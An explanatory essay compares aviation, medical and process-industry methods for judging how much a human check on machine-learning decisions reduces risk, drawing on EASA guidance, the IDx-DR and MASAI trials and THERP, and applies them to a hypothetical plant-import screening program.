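EASA considers the harm a failure could do separately from the human's role. For now, it will not accept machine learning in components that need the highest levels of safety assurance, because it has little experience with the methods for checking it. This limit applies even at Level 1, where the pilot makes every decision, so the pilot's power to override the software does not make up for weak evidence about it.

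None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second one in 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released a draft of Issue 03, which extends the concept paper to Level 3. Its announcement describes operations in which the user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

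In a submission to a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. The agency adds that a software tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but that a tool people rely on without such a check should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

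### An eye test that no specialist reviews

Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels and eventually cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that tests for this disease, diabetic retinopathy, without a specialist. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports that the patient should either see an eye specialist or repeat the test in a year. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

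The main trial had 900 participants. According to Sánchez, the system detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it, which met targets set in advance. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them to a specialist and miss 13. It would also refer 84 people without it.

A specialist examines the patients the software refers, but nobody reviews the photographs of those it clears, so nobody can correct its misses. This is easier to defend in an eye clinic than at a border because the disease usually progresses slowly and a missed patient should be back in a year. If the results of the two yearly tests were independent, the software would miss only 1.6 percent of patients with the disease both times. The real figure is probably higher, since a faint sign missed one year may look much the same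 the next.

The evidence supports only the use that the trial tested. The results could differ with another camera, another group of patients or a change in how clinics work. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning model that hospitals already used. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Mammograms that one radiologist reads

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed both. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms the software rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those it rated high risk. The software also marked suspicious areas in the images, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial.

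In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report on a trial of 105,934 women from four screening sites in the southwest of the country. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2 percent. If workload means the number of readings, about 12 percent of mammograms still needed a second radiologist, since sending every mammogram to only one would have cut the readings by 50 percent.

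Higher detection would be less reassuring if more of the missed cancers had turned out to be dangerous, so the final results cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other.

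The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 percent higher with AI support than with usual screening. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not show that AI-supported screening leads to fewer interval cancers. It did find higher sensitivity with AI, at 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have harmed anyone.

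MASAI compared a whole way of working with ordinary practice, so its results include the effects of any mistakes the software caused. The gains were evidently larger than the losses, which is consistent with the experiment in which radiologists often went along with wrong suggestions. The trial does not show how often a radiologist corrected the software, and it does not support removing the last radiologist, because at least one read every mammogram.

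MASAI thus tested the human's role as well as the software, whereas the eye trial tested the software alone. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. They scored 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, which is not a reliable difference, while the model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the trial is still a good example of an accurate model that did little to help its users.

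### Credit for answering an alarm

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries often use layers of protection analysis. They take one possible accident, estimate how often something will set it off, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails when needed.

Suppose a tank of solvent has a level controller that fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. When it fails, the tank keeps filling. A high-level alarm should prompt an operator to close a valve, and if that does not happen, an automatic cut-off should stop the flow. If the operator fails one time in 10 and the cut-off one time in 100, the expected frequency of an overflow is

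0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or once in 10,000 years.

Engineers commonly assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in 10, so the operator can reduce the estimated risk tenfold at most. This limit applies even after a perfect record in training, because a real emergency may come at night among dozens of other alarms. If the estimated risk is still too high to meet the company's target of no more than one overflow in 100,000 years, the company has to add another layer of protection or make the controller more reliable, rather than promise that the operator will be more careful.

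Even the tenfold credit applies only under certain conditions. The alarm must not depend on the part that failed. For example, if the alarm uses the same level gauge as the controller and the gauge sticks, the alarm won't sound. The operator needs a clear instruction and enough time to carry it out, and the company has to test the arrangement. If any of these conditions is missing, engineers should assume the operator will fail and give no credit.

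The limit of one in 10 is a convention, and it can be too generous. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, so as a layer of protection they would have cut the risk from bad advice by less than half.

### When the second check repeats the first mistake

If two people each overlook an open valve one time in 100, both will overlook it one time in 10,000 only if their checks are independent. Nuclear engineers allow for dependence between checks with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

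Let *N* be the second person's nominal error rate, meaning the rate without any influence from the first. THERP then gives the probability that the second person fails once the first has failed:

conditional error = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *N*

In one reading of the formula, the second person repeats the first one's mistake in a share *k* of cases and performs as usual in the rest. Under high dependence, *k* is one half, so the conditional error rate is (1 + *N*)/2. The table shows all five levels of dependence for two people who each have a nominal error rate of 0.01.

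| Dependence | Conditional error | Second check fails after the first | Both checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6.0% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15.1% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, the second check fails about half the time when the first has failed. Better training hardly helps. Even if it made the second person ten times more reliable, with a nominal error rate of 0.001, the conditional error rate would fall only from 50.5 to 50.05 percent. Reducing the dependence from high to low instead would bring it down to 6 percent.

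Analysts judge the level from circumstances, such as whether the two people work in the same place at the same time and use the same information. The values of *k* come from expert judgement, so they are no more exact than the limit on credit for answering an alarm. THERP deals with human actions, so applying it to an officer who checks a computer program extends the method. This seems reasonable when the officer looks at the program's answer and the photograph the program used.

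### Releasing cuttings under each method

In a hypothetical case, a country imports 20,000 consignments of rooted cuttings a year, and 200 of them carry a bacterial disease. A machine-learning program examines the documents and the photographs of the plants. It stops 180 of the infected consignments and clears the other 20.

A legal list of permitted decisions, like the one in Australia's biosecurity law, would allow the program to release cuttings, but it would not specify what an officer has to see or how many infected consignments the authority may let through.

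An authority that followed the aviation method would first describe the task and the conditions in which the program may work, including the species, the countries of origin and what happens when a camera is dirty, and then assign a level. At level 2A, an officer must be able to cross-check every release before the plants leave. With 250 working days, there are 80 consignments a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take one officer 400 minutes a day, so the role is realistic only if the officer has almost nothing else to do.

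If officers could step in only after an alert, the system would be at level 3A. If they could legally replace any release but had no alert to prompt them, the system would in practice be close to 3B. A list of permitted decisions does not show which level would apply to a particular program.

The medical method would require the authority to make a narrower claim and test it. The authority might propose using the program only to check chrysanthemum cuttings from approved nurseries for one disease, with a minimum sensitivity set in advance. To compare the program with ordinary inspection, it could assign consignments to one or the other at random, then inspect the buyers' greenhouses eight weeks later for infections, the equivalent of interval cancers.

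Such a trial would be slow. If each group had 10,000 consignments a year and missed 10 infected ones, the authority would need about 230 misses in each group, or 23 years of data, to rule out a 20 percent increase, the margin that MASAI used. Ruling out only a doubling would require 16 misses in each group, which would take less than two years. To shorten the trial, several countries could pool their results, or the authority could plant test consignments with a known infection.

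The process industry's method would estimate how much an officer's check reduces the risk. Suppose one in every 100 infected consignments that enter the country starts an outbreak, and an officer working alone misses 10 percent of infected consignments, which is usually the lowest failure rate the method allows for an operator. The table adds THERP's correction for dependence.

| Who checks the releases | Share of the program's misses that the officer also misses | Infected consignments released a year | Expected outbreaks |
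|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20 | One in 5 years |
| An officer who sees the program's answer and the same photographs (high dependence) | 55% | 11 | One in 9 years |
| An officer who examines the plants without seeing the answer (low dependence) | 14.5% | 2.9 | One in 34 years |

Both officers make the final decision in every case, so the two arrangements would equally satisfy a rule that required only a human decision. If the authority's target were one outbreak in 100 years, neither would meet it. An additional inspection in the buyers' greenhouses that stopped 90 percent of the remaining infections from spreading would meet the target with the second officer, but with the first it would fall just short, at one outbreak in 91 years.

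A plant health authority would probably do best to start with the process industry's method, which needs no trial and quickly identifies checks that deserve no credit, such as an officer who sees only the consignments the program has stopped. But its result depends on the accuracy of the numbers used, and the medical method is the way to get better ones. The aviation levels are most useful for writing down the officer's powers clearly enough for anyone to test them.

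### Late harm, rare events and missing feedback

All three methods work less well for plants. A pilot who doubts a landing has seconds to act and can see the runway. An infected cutting may look healthy for months, so an officer may have plenty of time to act but no warning. By the time the cutting wilts, the nursery may have sold the rest of the consignment to hundreds of gardeners. The eye disease also develops slowly, but the patient comes back for another test, whereas a consignment isn't retested once it has been split up and sold.

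Rare events also make a bad system look safe. If nobody checked the program's releases, the invented country would average one outbreak every five years, but it would still have a 37 percent chance of going five years without one. With the dependent officer, that chance would be 58 percent. Five years without an outbreak would therefore be weak evidence that the officer's check was working, although a minister might well take them as proof.

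The estimates also assume a disease that both the program and the officer could in principle recognise. Chemical engineers face surprises too, but the substances they handle do not evolve as plant diseases do. If a new disease is missing from both the training images and the officer's reference books, and one check fails to catch it, the other almost certainly will too. In THERP's terms this would be complete dependence, and the second check would add nothing.

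Feedback may be the hardest part to copy. The MASAI researchers could connect an interval cancer to a particular woman and to the screening that had missed it. Plant health authorities often cannot tell which consignment started an outbreak, or whether one did. This is why the one in 100 chance of an outbreak in the example is a guess, and a real authority's figure might not be much better. If the authority kept the photographs of each consignment and a record of who bought the plants, investigators could sometimes trace a diseased greenhouse back to the decision that let the disease in.
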